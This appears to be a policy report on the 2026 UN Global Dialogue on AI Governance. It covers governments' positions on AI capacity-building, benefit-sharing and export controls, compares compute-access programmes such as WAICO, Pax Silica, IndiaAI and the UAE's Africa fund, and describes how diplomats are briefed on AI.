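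### Who came to Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. About 30 of the 193 UN members therefore seem to have sent nobody, although the meeting was open to all of them. Guterres described all 193 as "stepping through" the door together, and his technology envoy announced more than 170 the same morning. The co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The envoy's figure of more than 4,000 people was for registrations.

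The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the previous six months. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that more than 500 of them asked for the process to continue after July.

Governments' preference for capacity-building does not necessarily conflict with most other groups' preference for safety, because the form let each respondent choose up to four themes. CFG, the European think tank that proposed a compute registry, chose safety, compatible rules, human rights and human oversight, but not capacity-building. The Global South Alliance, a civil society network, asked the Dialogue to build on the proposal for a global fund and to track the money (GSA, 2026). Its answer suggests that priorities differ partly between richer and poorer countries, not only between governments and other groups.

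Governments also have a practical reason to put capacity-building first. A health ministry, for example, has to decide whether to buy an AI system, find people to run it, and answer for its mistakes. It cannot enforce a safety standard without someone who can test the system. Research groups that already have this expertise may take it for granted.

### Who should pay, and on what terms

Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, Uruguay asked states to make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation and to put the voluntary financing options into practice. The group wanted lasting support for universities, regulators and research centres instead of isolated training courses. It also asked for technology transfer and help with access to data and digital infrastructure.

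The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) said that knowledge sharing and technology transfer "should be mandated", whereas the UN texts leave transfer to mutual agreement. A mandate would give a developing country a claim against a supplier that refused to share. But the South Centre did not specify who would impose the mandate, which technologies it would cover or what would happen to a company's trade secrets.

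The Group of 77's milder request is more likely to succeed, because donors can accept it without taking on a legal obligation. It may also suit two of the group's own members, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both are building large data centres, so a duty to share technology could eventually apply to them.

Several countries specified what they needed. Kenya asked for affordable compute, open datasets, accessible models and "fair financing" for regional infrastructure. Its minister argued that countries in the global South would otherwise remain consumers of technologies they had not shaped and bear risks they had not created. Costa Rica's minister said Latin America and the Caribbean had more than 660 million people but received only 1 per cent of global investment in AI. She argued that no country should be left out because it could not finance advanced computing alone, which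 is a good argument for shared clusters.

The Gulf states presented themselves as suppliers as well as customers. Saudi Arabia's minister complained that two countries held 90 per cent of the world's compute, and said Saudi Arabia planned to reach 6 gigawatts within a few years. The Emirati minister said his country was investing in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) groups middle powers with developing countries as lagging behind the United States and China. Both groups want chips, but wealthy countries mostly need permission to buy them and poor countries need someone else to pay for them.

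### Export controls under another name

Most speakers avoided naming American export controls, but the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building came close to naming them. China and Zambia founded this group of states, and Zambia spoke for it in Geneva. According to the United Nations transcript, the group urged states to refrain from "unilateral economic measures not in accordance with international law and the UN Charter". It also wanted to keep global supply chains stable.

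The wording would not settle a dispute about chips, because the United States could answer that its controls are lawful measures to protect national security, and the group's statement does not specify who should judge that claim. The group also asked for help for developing countries to build data centres and computing facilities. The two requests are linked because a donor's money would be of little use to a country that could not get an export licence.

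China's industry minister said that all countries had an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it. He offered cooperation on capacity-building and praised Chinese open-source models, including DeepSeek's, for lowering the cost of adoption. He did not offer chips, which is unsurprising because China is short of advanced ones itself. It can share a model's weights without giving up any hardware.

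China told the Dialogue that the UN should be the primary channel for AI governance, but it is also building its own institution. Later in July, it hosted an AI conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. In the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), the chair again emphasized capacity-building and called for urgent action on the "uneven distribution of resources".

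### Who should write the rules

The American position has changed the most since 2024. Under President Biden, the United States wrote the first General Assembly resolution on AI. In September 2025, a White House official told the Security Council that the Trump administration rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the Scientific Panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

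The United States still took part in the Dialogue, but at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. This position is compatible with sharing American products and training people to use them, but much less so with a UN body that could decide who gets American chips.

The EU put more emphasis on safeguards. Its representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner and colleagues. Among member states, France wanted open-source models to widen access, and Spain wanted independent evaluation and common standards. Luxembourg's prime minister said governments should be ready for binding international rules where voluntary principles fell short, and gave military AI as an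 example.

In its submission, the American technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked for companies to take part in the process "on equal footing with governments". Cambodia's minister seemed to have a smaller role in mind when he invited companies to join governments as a "junior partner". Companies know things that regulators need to learn, such as how customers use their models. But equal footing would give the firms that sell most of the world's AI the same standing as the states that have to protect people from its failures. CCIA's request is therefore more persuasive for technical discussions than for decisions about public duties.

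### What the session on AI divides revealed

UNCTAD's acting head advised the session on AI divides to "follow the money", saying that two economies hosted most of the investment in AI and semiconductors. Poorer countries received only 10 per cent of the investment in AI, chips, clean energy and other strategic sectors, which was half their share in other industries. He said a data centre needs reliable power, water for cooling, fast connections, skilled staff and predictable rules on data in the same place, and investors go elsewhere if any of these is missing.

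Lesotho's deputy minister said his government had found data to be a bigger barrier than access to compute, which he said most people would name as the main one. Public records are often scattered across ministries in formats that computers cannot easily combine. He ranked skills second. If countries solved these two problems, he argued, demand for AI would rise and "make compute available".

Lesotho's order makes sense for public services, because a tax office with disorganised records could not make good use of a cluster. It is less convincing for the supply of chips, because UNCTAD's account suggests that investors also want electricity and internet connections, which better records would not provide. Lesotho's minister described problems with both. The minister said networks covered the whole country but only half its people had internet access, and some had to walk long distances just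 to charge a phone.

El Salvador's vice-president gave an example of equipment arriving before reliable internet access. His government had distributed more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets to schools, but some students in mountainous areas with poor connections used them to play solitaire. The government later used Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, to connect the country, and obtained free AI tutors for students through an agreement with Musk's company xAI.

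The vice-president presented this as a success, and it may be one, but he gave no test results. The arrangement also makes El Salvador's schools depend on one businessman for both the connection and the tutor. The country could reduce that dependence by keeping lessons and pupils' records in a format other systems could use.

Developing countries can gain influence in some areas without owning many chips. An official of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets technical standards, said more than a third of the countries on its joint AI committee had developing economies. These committees decide by consensus, so a country can object to a proposal even if its AI industry is small. But it needs experts with the time to read drafts and attend meetings, so limited capacity is still a problem.

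### Benefit-sharing, capacity-building or access?

The South Centre was unusual in using the term "benefit-sharing". It asked for a system of AI governance that "facilitates benefit-sharing among all stakeholders" and for AI's benefits to be shared fairly with individuals and communities. The Group of 77 and the Group of Friends spoke mainly of capacity-building. China's minister spoke of sharing the "AI dividend", which sounds similar to benefit-sharing, but did not propose dividing any revenue.

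The choice of term affects what a country can reasonably ask for. Suppose a foreign company trains a model to read X-rays, using records from a country's public hospitals. If the government negotiates for access, it may get a discount on the finished product. If it negotiates for capacity-building, it might get a course for radiographers or help for the regulator. Under benefit-sharing, it could ask for part of the revenue or a permanent copy of the model, on the grounds that its patients helped create it.

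Benefit-sharing already has a legal meaning in another field. Under the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, a company that develops a product from a country's plants or other genetic resources is supposed to share the benefits with that country. The South Centre's first request is similar. It asks states to treat national training data as a "sovereign resource" and benefit fairly from its use. Libya's representative explicitly compared data to natural resources and said African countries would refuse to let others exploit their data without a return.

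The comparison works well for a distinct collection, such as hospital scans, because a contract can identify the data and set a price before training begins. It is much weaker for text a developer has already collected from the internet. A frontier model is trained on trillions of tokens, and there is no agreed way to calculate what one country's share contributed. Even the Nagoya Protocol leaves the details to "mutually agreed terms", so a government with little bargaining power could still get a poor deal.

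"Capacity-building" is easier for all sides to accept because it does not imply that anyone owes a share of their profits. The United States can support it as a way to spread American products, and China as a way to build partnerships. But the term is so flexible that a donor can claim success after paying for a few workshops. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* calls for a broader commitment from states, covering institutions and human rights as well as technical skills. Developing countries could make the term more useful by attaching an amount, a date and a result to each promise.

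The co-chairs of the Dialogue took a middle position in their summary of where states were converging. They wrote that governments and others should build "capacity, not access alone", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They also called for sustained investment and access to "relevant technologies and resources". The four areas of convergence do not include the term "benefit-sharing", a sum of money or a duty to transfer technology. The summary is the co-chairs' own account, so it does not bind governments.

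### What the Scientific Panel found about access

The Panel's preliminary report supports the co-chairs' distinction. Loreto Bravo, who presented its economic findings to the Dialogue, said that access is "not the same as benefit". A country may have AI tools without the data, skills or institutions it needs to use them well. Productivity has risen in some well-defined tasks, but these gains do not automatically spread to the whole economy.

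In one of the Panel's health examples, AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The programme prevented blindness because an existing care network could treat the people whose scans showed a problem. In a district with no eye doctors, the same software would have diagnosed the disease, but few patients would have been treated.

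Access to AI can harm people when the system handles their language badly. Maria Ressa, one of the Panel's co-chairs, described machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The system translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and mistranslated "antibiotics", so patients were told they had received intravenous insecticides. Cheaper access to this system would have spread the errors to more people. The Panel found that at least 1,000 more languages already have the foundations needed for AI, so better coverage is a realistic goal.

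The Panel returned to the subject in a November 2026 brief on capacity-building. The UN Innovation Network's summary of it, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, says countries can build AI capacity in several ways and do not all have to develop frontier models. Tools for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital data. The Panel suggests that countries work with native speakers to develop their own tests.

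This last suggestion may be the best starting point for many governments. A set of test questions in a national language costs far less than a computing cluster, and a ministry can use it to compare every model it considers buying. It would also serve both of the priorities that divided the consultation, because a country that can test a system is better able to use it and to protect people from it.

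The finding that access does not guarantee benefits is convincing, but it does not show that countries can do without chips. A supplier could misuse the finding to justify offering training while refusing to sell hardware. The UN Innovation Network summary calls compute "only part of the story", and lists shared computing among the ways countries are building capacity. Bravo noted that the evidence comes mainly from advanced economies, large firms and English-speaking places, so it is thin where governments most need it. The Panel can therefore tell a low-income country that chips alone will not be enough, but not how to divide a fixed budget between chips, data and people.

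### No limits on compute, and a second Dialogue

None of the General Assembly's four texts endorses a limit on computing power for a training run, a company or a country. They treat compute as something most countries need more of. Guterres came closest to addressing the safety side of compute governance when he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to verify risks. A government could use a compute threshold to decide which systems count as frontier, but he did not propose one.

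Few states would currently sponsor a limit on computing power. Developing countries want more of it, the Group of Friends opposes unilateral restrictions, and the United States rejects UN control of AI. A cap on only the largest training runs would not affect most countries, but its supporters would still have to persuade poorer states that it would not later be used as a reason to deny them chips.

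AI came up again in September 2026, in the Security Council and in the General Assembly's annual debate. The Council can impose duties on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The Assembly has no veto, but it cannot order a state to share chips or stop a training run. Speeches in either body do not create obligations, though they can show where governments might agree.

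The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back to back with the UN's forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its co-chairs, according to the United Nations page. Saint Kitts and Nevis is a small island state with little or no AI industry, while South Korea is one of the main producers of the memory that AI chips need. The Panel's next annual report will inform the meeting.

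Governments will also have to decide whether to extend the Dialogue, since its mandate covers no further session. Tanner and colleagues note that the New York meeting coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which gives states an opportunity to do so. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised in July, some participants saw the first session as the first real chance for the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the debate too abstract. A delegation that wants computing power can also use the review to ask who will contribute to the fund, how much, and by when, since the earlier texts left this out.

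## Which programmes already offer countries compute or AI access?

Many programmes promise countries AI or computing power, but few had delivered much by November 2026. India's large public computing scheme serves users in India. The United Arab Emirates says it has begun spending a $1 billion allocation for Africa. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the US-led Pax Silica and several development banks had mostly signed agreements, set targets or decided where to start.

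| Provider | Recipients | What it provides | Sum | Conditions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, led by China | 38 founding members | Training, joint research, contacts between buyers and suppliers | None announced | States join by treaty | Signed in July; China ratified in November and is still setting it up |
| Pax Fund, United States | Pax Silica members, starting with Panama | A platform to track and speed up shipments | Three awards of $1–50 million each | Applicants compete for awards | Call for applicants opened in July |
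| India's AI mission | Approved users in India | Cheap time on more than 38,000 GPUs | About $1.25 billion over five years for the whole mission | Government approves users | Operating |
| World Bank | Africa and Latin America first | Shared GPU time | None announced | Users pay for the time they use | Announced in October |
| United Arab Emirates | African countries | Finance for AI projects | $1 billion | Supports purchases from UAE exporters, partly through loans | Official says over 10 per cent is "being deployed" |
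| African Development Bank and UNDP | Five African countries, then 20 by the end of 2027 | Country studies, project preparation, meetings with investors | Target of $1 billion a year for ten years | Projects must be ready for financing | Preparing to start in the first countries |
| South Korea, through the Asian Development Bank | Developing economies in Asia and the Pacific | Advice, research, trials and project preparation | $20 million | Bank manages the fund | Agreement signed in November |
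| UNDP and GSMA | AI developers in Africa | Better access to compute for pilot projects | None announced | None published | Partnership signed |

The sums are not directly comparable. South Korea's $20 million is the size of a fund, while the UAE's $1 billion includes loans. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) hope to coordinate $1 billion a year, but they expect governments and private investors to supply much of it.

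### What WAICO offers its members

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement a year later. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards policy, reported in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that eight more countries soon joined. The 37 members included 13 African countries, among them Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa, as well as Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and Iran.

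Membership of the World AI Cooperation Organisation had reached 38 by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A foreign ministry spokesman said China would keep working to make the organisation operational, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South.

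WAICO has a council that takes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. According to SESEC, its three priorities are to help members cooperate on policy, training and research, to support the UN's work on AI, and to match countries that want AI with suppliers. For example, a farming ministry that wanted to identify crop diseases might find a company with a suitable tool through WAICO, then negotiate a price. SESEC mentions no guaranteed supply of chips, and no duty to limit training runs or buy Chinese products.

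China will probably supply much of what WAICO's members buy, since it has by far the largest AI industry among them. This could suit a ministry that wants a cheap tool soon, but changing supplier later could be expensive, particularly if its data and software work only with Chinese systems. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, reports that WAICO will harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI. The standards would make changing supplier easier if they are open, and harder if they are built around one country's products. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

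President Xi has made a more measurable promise, saying China would fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training programmes, seminars and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. But a "project" could mean one researcher's grant or a new laboratory, so recipients would need to know the budget. They would also need to know who owns the results.

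### What Pax Silica members receive and undertake

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative, in December 2025. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, none of them African. Most signatories contribute something the United States needs. Investing News Network's *Pax Silica* (2026) cites Japan's chemicals for chipmaking, South Korea's memory chips and Australia's rare earths. The Philippines joined in April, hoping to use its copper and nickel to move beyond low-margin work in the chip industry, but the programme has met local resistance.

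Ten members made more specific commitments on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reproduces the State Department's announcement, lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They agreed to protect sensitive AI technology and its supporting infrastructure, such as ports, power systems and communications networks. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes the signatories' concern, stated in the declaration, that "hostile actors" could gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage by acquiring this technology.

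The declaration does not name China, but Beijing objected to it. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman who called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "exclusive groupings". However, Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, so a country can seek American minerals deals and Chinese training at the same time, as long as neither side makes it choose.

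In return for these commitments, Pax Silica members get contacts, investment opportunities and a say in joint projects. The San Francisco signatories plan working groups on subjects including AI adoption, supply chains and security. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that they will also share information about where supply chains need diversifying and explore economic hubs to attract investment. A government could use these groups to find partners for a data centre, but it would still have to pay for the chips.

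The Pax Fund is also small. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department expects to sign three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, for a total of at most $150 million. The money comes from an older American fund for technology security. The Pax Fund will pay for the shipping platform that begins in Panama's ports, not for chips or cloud time. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), the platform will offer trusted partners pre-approved processing, cargo checks and AI risk assessments.

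Membership does not exempt a country from American export controls either. Singapore and the UAE both signed the San Francisco Declaration, but shipments of advanced chips to them can still need a licence. Any help members get with access to American chips therefore depends on separate decisions by the US government.

The main American offer is commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages, which combine American chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. A country that buys a complete package avoids having to make separple products work together, but every part of its system then depends on companies that answer to one government. Trump's suggestion in Shenzhen that he might prohibit American companies from building data centres abroad adds to the risk, because a customer might be unable to expand a system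 it had already bought.

### India's public compute and the February summit

India's cabinet approved its AI mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Private companies supply GPUs, and the government subsidises approved users. In 2025 the government advertised an average price of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) per GPU-hour, which is one chip running for an hour. This is much lower than the $2.74 an hour that customers were paying for an H100 in October 2026, although the two prices are not directly comparable because the Indian scheme includes several kinds of chip.

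The IndiaAI Mission provides more than 38,000 GPUs, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), the record of a session at India's AI summit on 20 February. Running all year, they would provide about 333 million GPU-hours, which is a lot for universities and small companies but not for frontier training. Even if every GPU were an H100, one 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 32,000 of them, and almost all other users would have to wait three months. The number of GPUs does not show how busy they are or who uses them.

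The scheme lets the Indian government decide who gets computing time and what they pay, and it can favour work on health or Indian languages over more profitable work. The government has much less control over the supply of new chips, since most of the best ones come from American companies, so it has reason to care about export controls even though the machines are in India.

At the summit, India also presented a plan for MAITRI, a platform through which countries could share computing power, data and models. The name means "friendship" in Hindi and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official, chaired the working group with Kenya and Egypt that proposed the platform. He told the session that most countries wanted "agency in AI" as well as access to it.

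Garg described MAITRI as voluntary, non-binding and modular, so a country could share a dataset without offering any chips. This should make the platform easy to join, but the main problem remains that it can help users find spare GPU time only if someone is willing to offer it. India has enough GPUs to do so, and reserving a share of their time for foreign users would make MAITRI a source of compute. With 1 per cent of the mission's capacity, India could provide 3.3 million GPU-hours a year.

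Other speakers at the summit suggested simpler arrangements. Rajesh Nambiar, head of the Indian technology trade association NASSCOM, recommended shared GPU clusters and cloud credits so that developing countries would not each have to build a frontier model (Digital Watch, *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*, 2026). NASSCOM's members include companies that could supply these services, but the advice is sensible for countries that mainly want to adapt existing models.

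### What the development banks have announced

The World Bank announced its AI Infrastructure and Readiness Initiative in Seoul on 20 October 2026. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reports that the initiative would offer emerging economies shared GPU time, beginning in Africa and Latin America, and that customers would pay only for what they used. The Bank presents this as an alternative to expensive national data centres and plans to support it through loans, policy advice, private investment and guarantees.

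This could suit a research group that needs a powerful machine for a short time. Renting eight H100s for two weeks would cost about $7,400 at $2.74 an hour per chip, while buying them at $35,000 each would cost $280,000 before electricity and maintenance. But the World Bank has not announced a price, a budget or the location of the chips. If the Bank charged the full market rate, it would mainly make renting easier, and the poorest users would still need grants.

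The African Development Bank and UNDP launched their AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. According to iAfrica, an African technology news site, officials first study where AI could make a country's economy more productive. They then prepare projects for investors to consider, and bring investors and governments together to finance them. A country could end up with compute, electricity or a training programme, depending on the study's recommendations.

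The initiative's backers hope it will contribute to 25 million new jobs by 2035. Its $10 billion amounts to only $400 per job, so most of the jobs would have to come from other investment and from companies that use AI to grow. The number of projects that receive financing will be a better early measure of progress than the jobs forecast.

South Korea's fund at the Asian Development Bank is far smaller but more definite. Korea and the bank signed an agreement for $20 million in November, according to WAM (2026), the UAE's state news agency. The money will help governments assess their readiness, test AI in public services and prepare larger investments. The fund is too small to pay for many national schemes, but it could, for example, pay for an education ministry to try an AI tutor in a few schools before deciding whether to borrow for a national scheme.

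UNDP has also signed a partnership with the GSMA, which represents mobile phone companies, to improve access to compute for AI pilots in Africa. iAfrica notes that the partners have published no budget, timetable or amount of computing time. The partnership will also help developers connect with universities and mobile networks. Separately, the GSMA is supporting pilot language models in Amharic, isiZulu, Kiswahili and two other languages. Companies and ministries elsewhere in Africa could build on those models even if the promised compute arrives late.

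### Following the UAE's $1 billion

At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the UAE announced a $1 billion programme to fund AI projects in African countries, in areas such as health, education and farming. It said the programme would also create opportunities for UAE technology companies.

The Abu Dhabi Exports Office (Adex) arranges the financing. If a health ministry wants to buy software that reads chest X-rays from a UAE company, the company can approach Adex, which can lend the purchase price to the ministry's government. The government pays the company, then repays Adex. Adex also hopes to work with insurers and the African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank), which could cover some of the risk that the government fails to repay.

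A year after the announcement, Stefaniya Ilina of Adex said the office had received inquiries for over $1 billion and that more than 10 per cent of the allocation was "being currently deployed". Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026) reports that UAE exporters had been approaching Adex for financing. The inquiries are good evidence that companies want to sell AI in Africa, but weaker evidence of demand from African ministries.

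The 10 per cent figure means that over $100 million is in use in some form, which puts the UAE ahead of most other programmes. "Deployed" could mean that Adex has signed a loan, that a company has shipped equipment or that patients are already benefiting. Khaleej Times does not name an African hospital, school or ministry that uses a system the programme paid for, so public information traces the money announced at the G20 only as far as Adex, the export office.

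At the same forum, Shadab Khan of ADIA Lab, an Abu Dhabi research institute, presented a tool that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, which gives an idea of what users might receive. Khan said that in a two-year "shadow" trial, in which the tool ran alongside normal care, it reduced radiologists' workload by 80 per cent without missing any scans that showed disease. His team had also tested it on more than 70,000 images from people of African origin. These are the developers' own results, and no one announced that the UAE's programme would pay for the tool. It can run inside a hospital on hardware that costs as little as $200, so a hospital could keep using it even if the supplier lost interest.

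A ministry that borrows from Adex should ask for something similar. It may still be repaying a loan for a three-year cloud subscription after the service has ended, whereas software that runs on local machines may keep working after the loan is repaid.

### Would pooled compute work for smaller states?

Chatham House suggests that countries form "compute coalitions" to pool computing resources, infrastructure and expertise, so that they depend less on the United States and China. It gives three examples: the EU's AI Continent Action Plan, Brazil's support for 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African "AI factory" initiative that develops models in African languages and charges for services in local currencies.

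None of these three examples is a good test of whether several small states could jointly own a cluster and keep it in use. The EU can build large shared machines, but it already has common laws and a budget, which most groups of smaller states lack. Brazil's projects share expertise and could help members decide what to compute before they buy a cluster. The African initiative reduces the risk that a university paying in dollars can afford fewer GPU-hours when its own currency falls.

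There is some evidence on how much computing power such a cluster would need. At the February summit, Shikoh Gitau, who runs the technology company Qhala, estimated that Africa needed 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and had access to only about 5 per cent of that. She expected the need to reach 7.5 million within three years. The current need is surprisingly small for a continent, equivalent to about 285 GPUs running day and night. The estimate probably covers projects that could use the time soon, not everything that Africans might do with cheaper compute.

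By Gitau's figures, one cluster of 1,000 GPUs could provide 8.76 million GPU-hours a year, enough to cover the higher estimate. If each of Africa's 54 countries built a cluster of that size, most of the chips would be idle. At $2.74 an hour, 2.5 million GPU-hours would cost about $6.9 million, so the $100 million that the UAE says it is deploying could pay for the continent's current need for over 14 years. Finding someone to organise the purchase may therefore be a bigger problem than finding the money. Gitau said she had been negotiating for 1.5 million GPU-hours, and that having a precise number made the talks more productive.

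Owning chips can cost more than renting them if they often sit idle. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs that cost $35 million and lasted five years would cost $7 million a year, plus about $1.1 million a year for electricity. Each GPU-hour used would cost about 92 cents if the cluster ran all the time, but about $2.77 if it ran only a third of the time, slightly more than renting an H100. Staff and a building would add to the cost. Martin Tisné, who founded Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI, warned the summit about "white elephant" data centres that lack the local data, models and skills to attract users.

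Gitau ranked Nigeria highest for compute demand because it has many internet users and a strong online economy, but its electricity supply and institutions make it a difficult place to invest. A shared cluster in a neighbouring country with more reliable power could still serve Nigerian customers. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, asked whether some developing countries should put energy for their people before compute. His question is a good objection to a national cluster that would compete with homes for electricity, but a much weaker one to renting a few hundred GPUs in another country.

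Network delay is a weaker objection to sharing compute than some speakers suggested. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance told the summit that a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds made sharing impractical for India and Indonesia. But a delay of that size hardly affects training or chatbots, so the two countries could train models on a shared cluster and run only the services that need faster responses nearer to their users.

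Data rules could cause more trouble. Nigeria now requires companies to store the country's regulated payment data locally, and financial institutions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. According to Emeka Onyia of Afreximbank, this has led companies to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Nigerian data centres. Nigerian banks could not keep those records only in a cluster in Ghana, for example, but the rule would not stop a university from sending crop photographs there. A coalition should therefore agree on which data its members can share before choosing a cluster's size and location.

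At another session of the Indian summit, Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla recommended federated learning, in which each participant trains a model on its own data and shares only the weights. Hospitals in five countries, for example, could improve the same model without sending scans abroad. But each hospital would need its own hardware, which removes part of the reason for a shared cluster. The method is probably most useful when the data are sensitive but the model is small.

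According to Digital Watch's record of the session, Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House argued that countries that pool compute also need a common approach to governance, and that the benefits must greatly outweigh what each could achieve alone. A coalition could start by renting time together for a year, an approach Seow suggested for negotiating better prices. If members used most of the hours and paid on time, they would have a much stronger case for buying a cluster. Afreximbank is already discussing data centres that neighbouring countries could share.

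### Control, a service or a market?

India's scheme gives a government the most control, because officials can decide who uses the machines. The World Bank would offer a service that countries could buy without owning hardware, so they would have little control but would avoid paying for idle chips. If the Bank used several cloud companies and let customers move their work between them, it could reduce customers' dependence on any one supplier.

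The UAE's programme and the American export packages create markets for companies in the donor country. The buyer can benefit too, since the exporter may have the best product and export finance can make it affordable. But the donor benefits even if the project fails, as long as the exporter gets paid. A recipient government could ask for competitive bids, staged payments tied to successful tests, and the right to spend part of the loan on local companies. Mansoor Al Mansoori of the Emirati company G42 told the Abu Dhabi forum that the UAE's programme should help African countries build their own capabilities, and letting them use the loans to pay local engineers would be a good start.

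WAICO could offer any of the three. Joint research that leaves members with their own models would give them some control, while a list of Chinese suppliers would mainly create a market for those companies. The Korean fund and the African Development Bank's initiative mostly pay for the stage before this choice, when a government works out what it needs. Their advisers could help most by comparing offers from several countries, along with the option of running an open-weight model on rented chips, before a ministry signs a contract that runs past the minister's term.

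## How are diplomats briefed, and how accurate are the briefings?

Diplomats learn about AI from think tanks, UN bodies and university courses, often in sessions lasting only a morning. Outside organisations do much of the teaching, partly because the UN has little money for it. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) notes that the UN gave the Global Dialogue no new funds from its regular budget.

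### Who teaches, and in what form

The Simon Institute has briefed diplomats on compute governance and benefit-sharing. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* lists a three-part series on AI governance for permanent missions in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, and live demonstrations of AI systems. The institute has also held workshops for diplomats negotiating the design of the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, and gives individual talks on request.

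The Simon Institute's Geneva session on compute was a breakfast with two outside experts, Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Lennart Heim, who was an information scientist at RAND, an American research organisation. According to the event page, *AI Governance & The Role of Compute Providers*, their subject was an international system under which AI developers and compute providers would report what they do. The page lists seven attendees, though others may have come without registering there.

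Trager had argued for such a system at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, saying it would expose developers who split a training run between cloud companies in several countries to avoid scrutiny. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), he also acknowledged that customers would worry about confidentiality and that states might need exemptions for national security. Those exemptions could seriously weaken the system, because they might cover the clusters that other governments most want to know about.

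The largest of these courses with a published attendance figure took place in New York on 6 and 7 February 2024. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, ran it with the Simon Institute and Costa Rica's permanent mission for over 60 participants from dozens of countries (UNITAR 2024). Its four sessions covered the technical basics of AI, its risks and opportunities, methods of governing it, and the UN's role. Participants also worked through scenarios. The guest expert was Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, who has written about international institutions for AI. The organisers wanted to prepare diplomats to negotiate the Global Digital Compact, which states adopted seven months later.

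The UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, holds meetings for more senior people. On 5 February 2026 it brought together ambassadors, UN officials, companies and civil society groups for two hours to discuss the Panel and the Dialogue. The ambassadors of Kenya and South Korea and a senior British diplomat opened the meeting. Participants discussed how scientists can mislead governments by claiming too much, or by claiming so little that uncertainty becomes an excuse for doing nothing.

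The UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), its summary of the meeting, illustrates the second problem. It says AI could contribute $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, without giving a source or a range. The accounting firm PwC published the same figure in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so a delegate who repeated it in 2026 would be quoting an old forecast about a very different technology.

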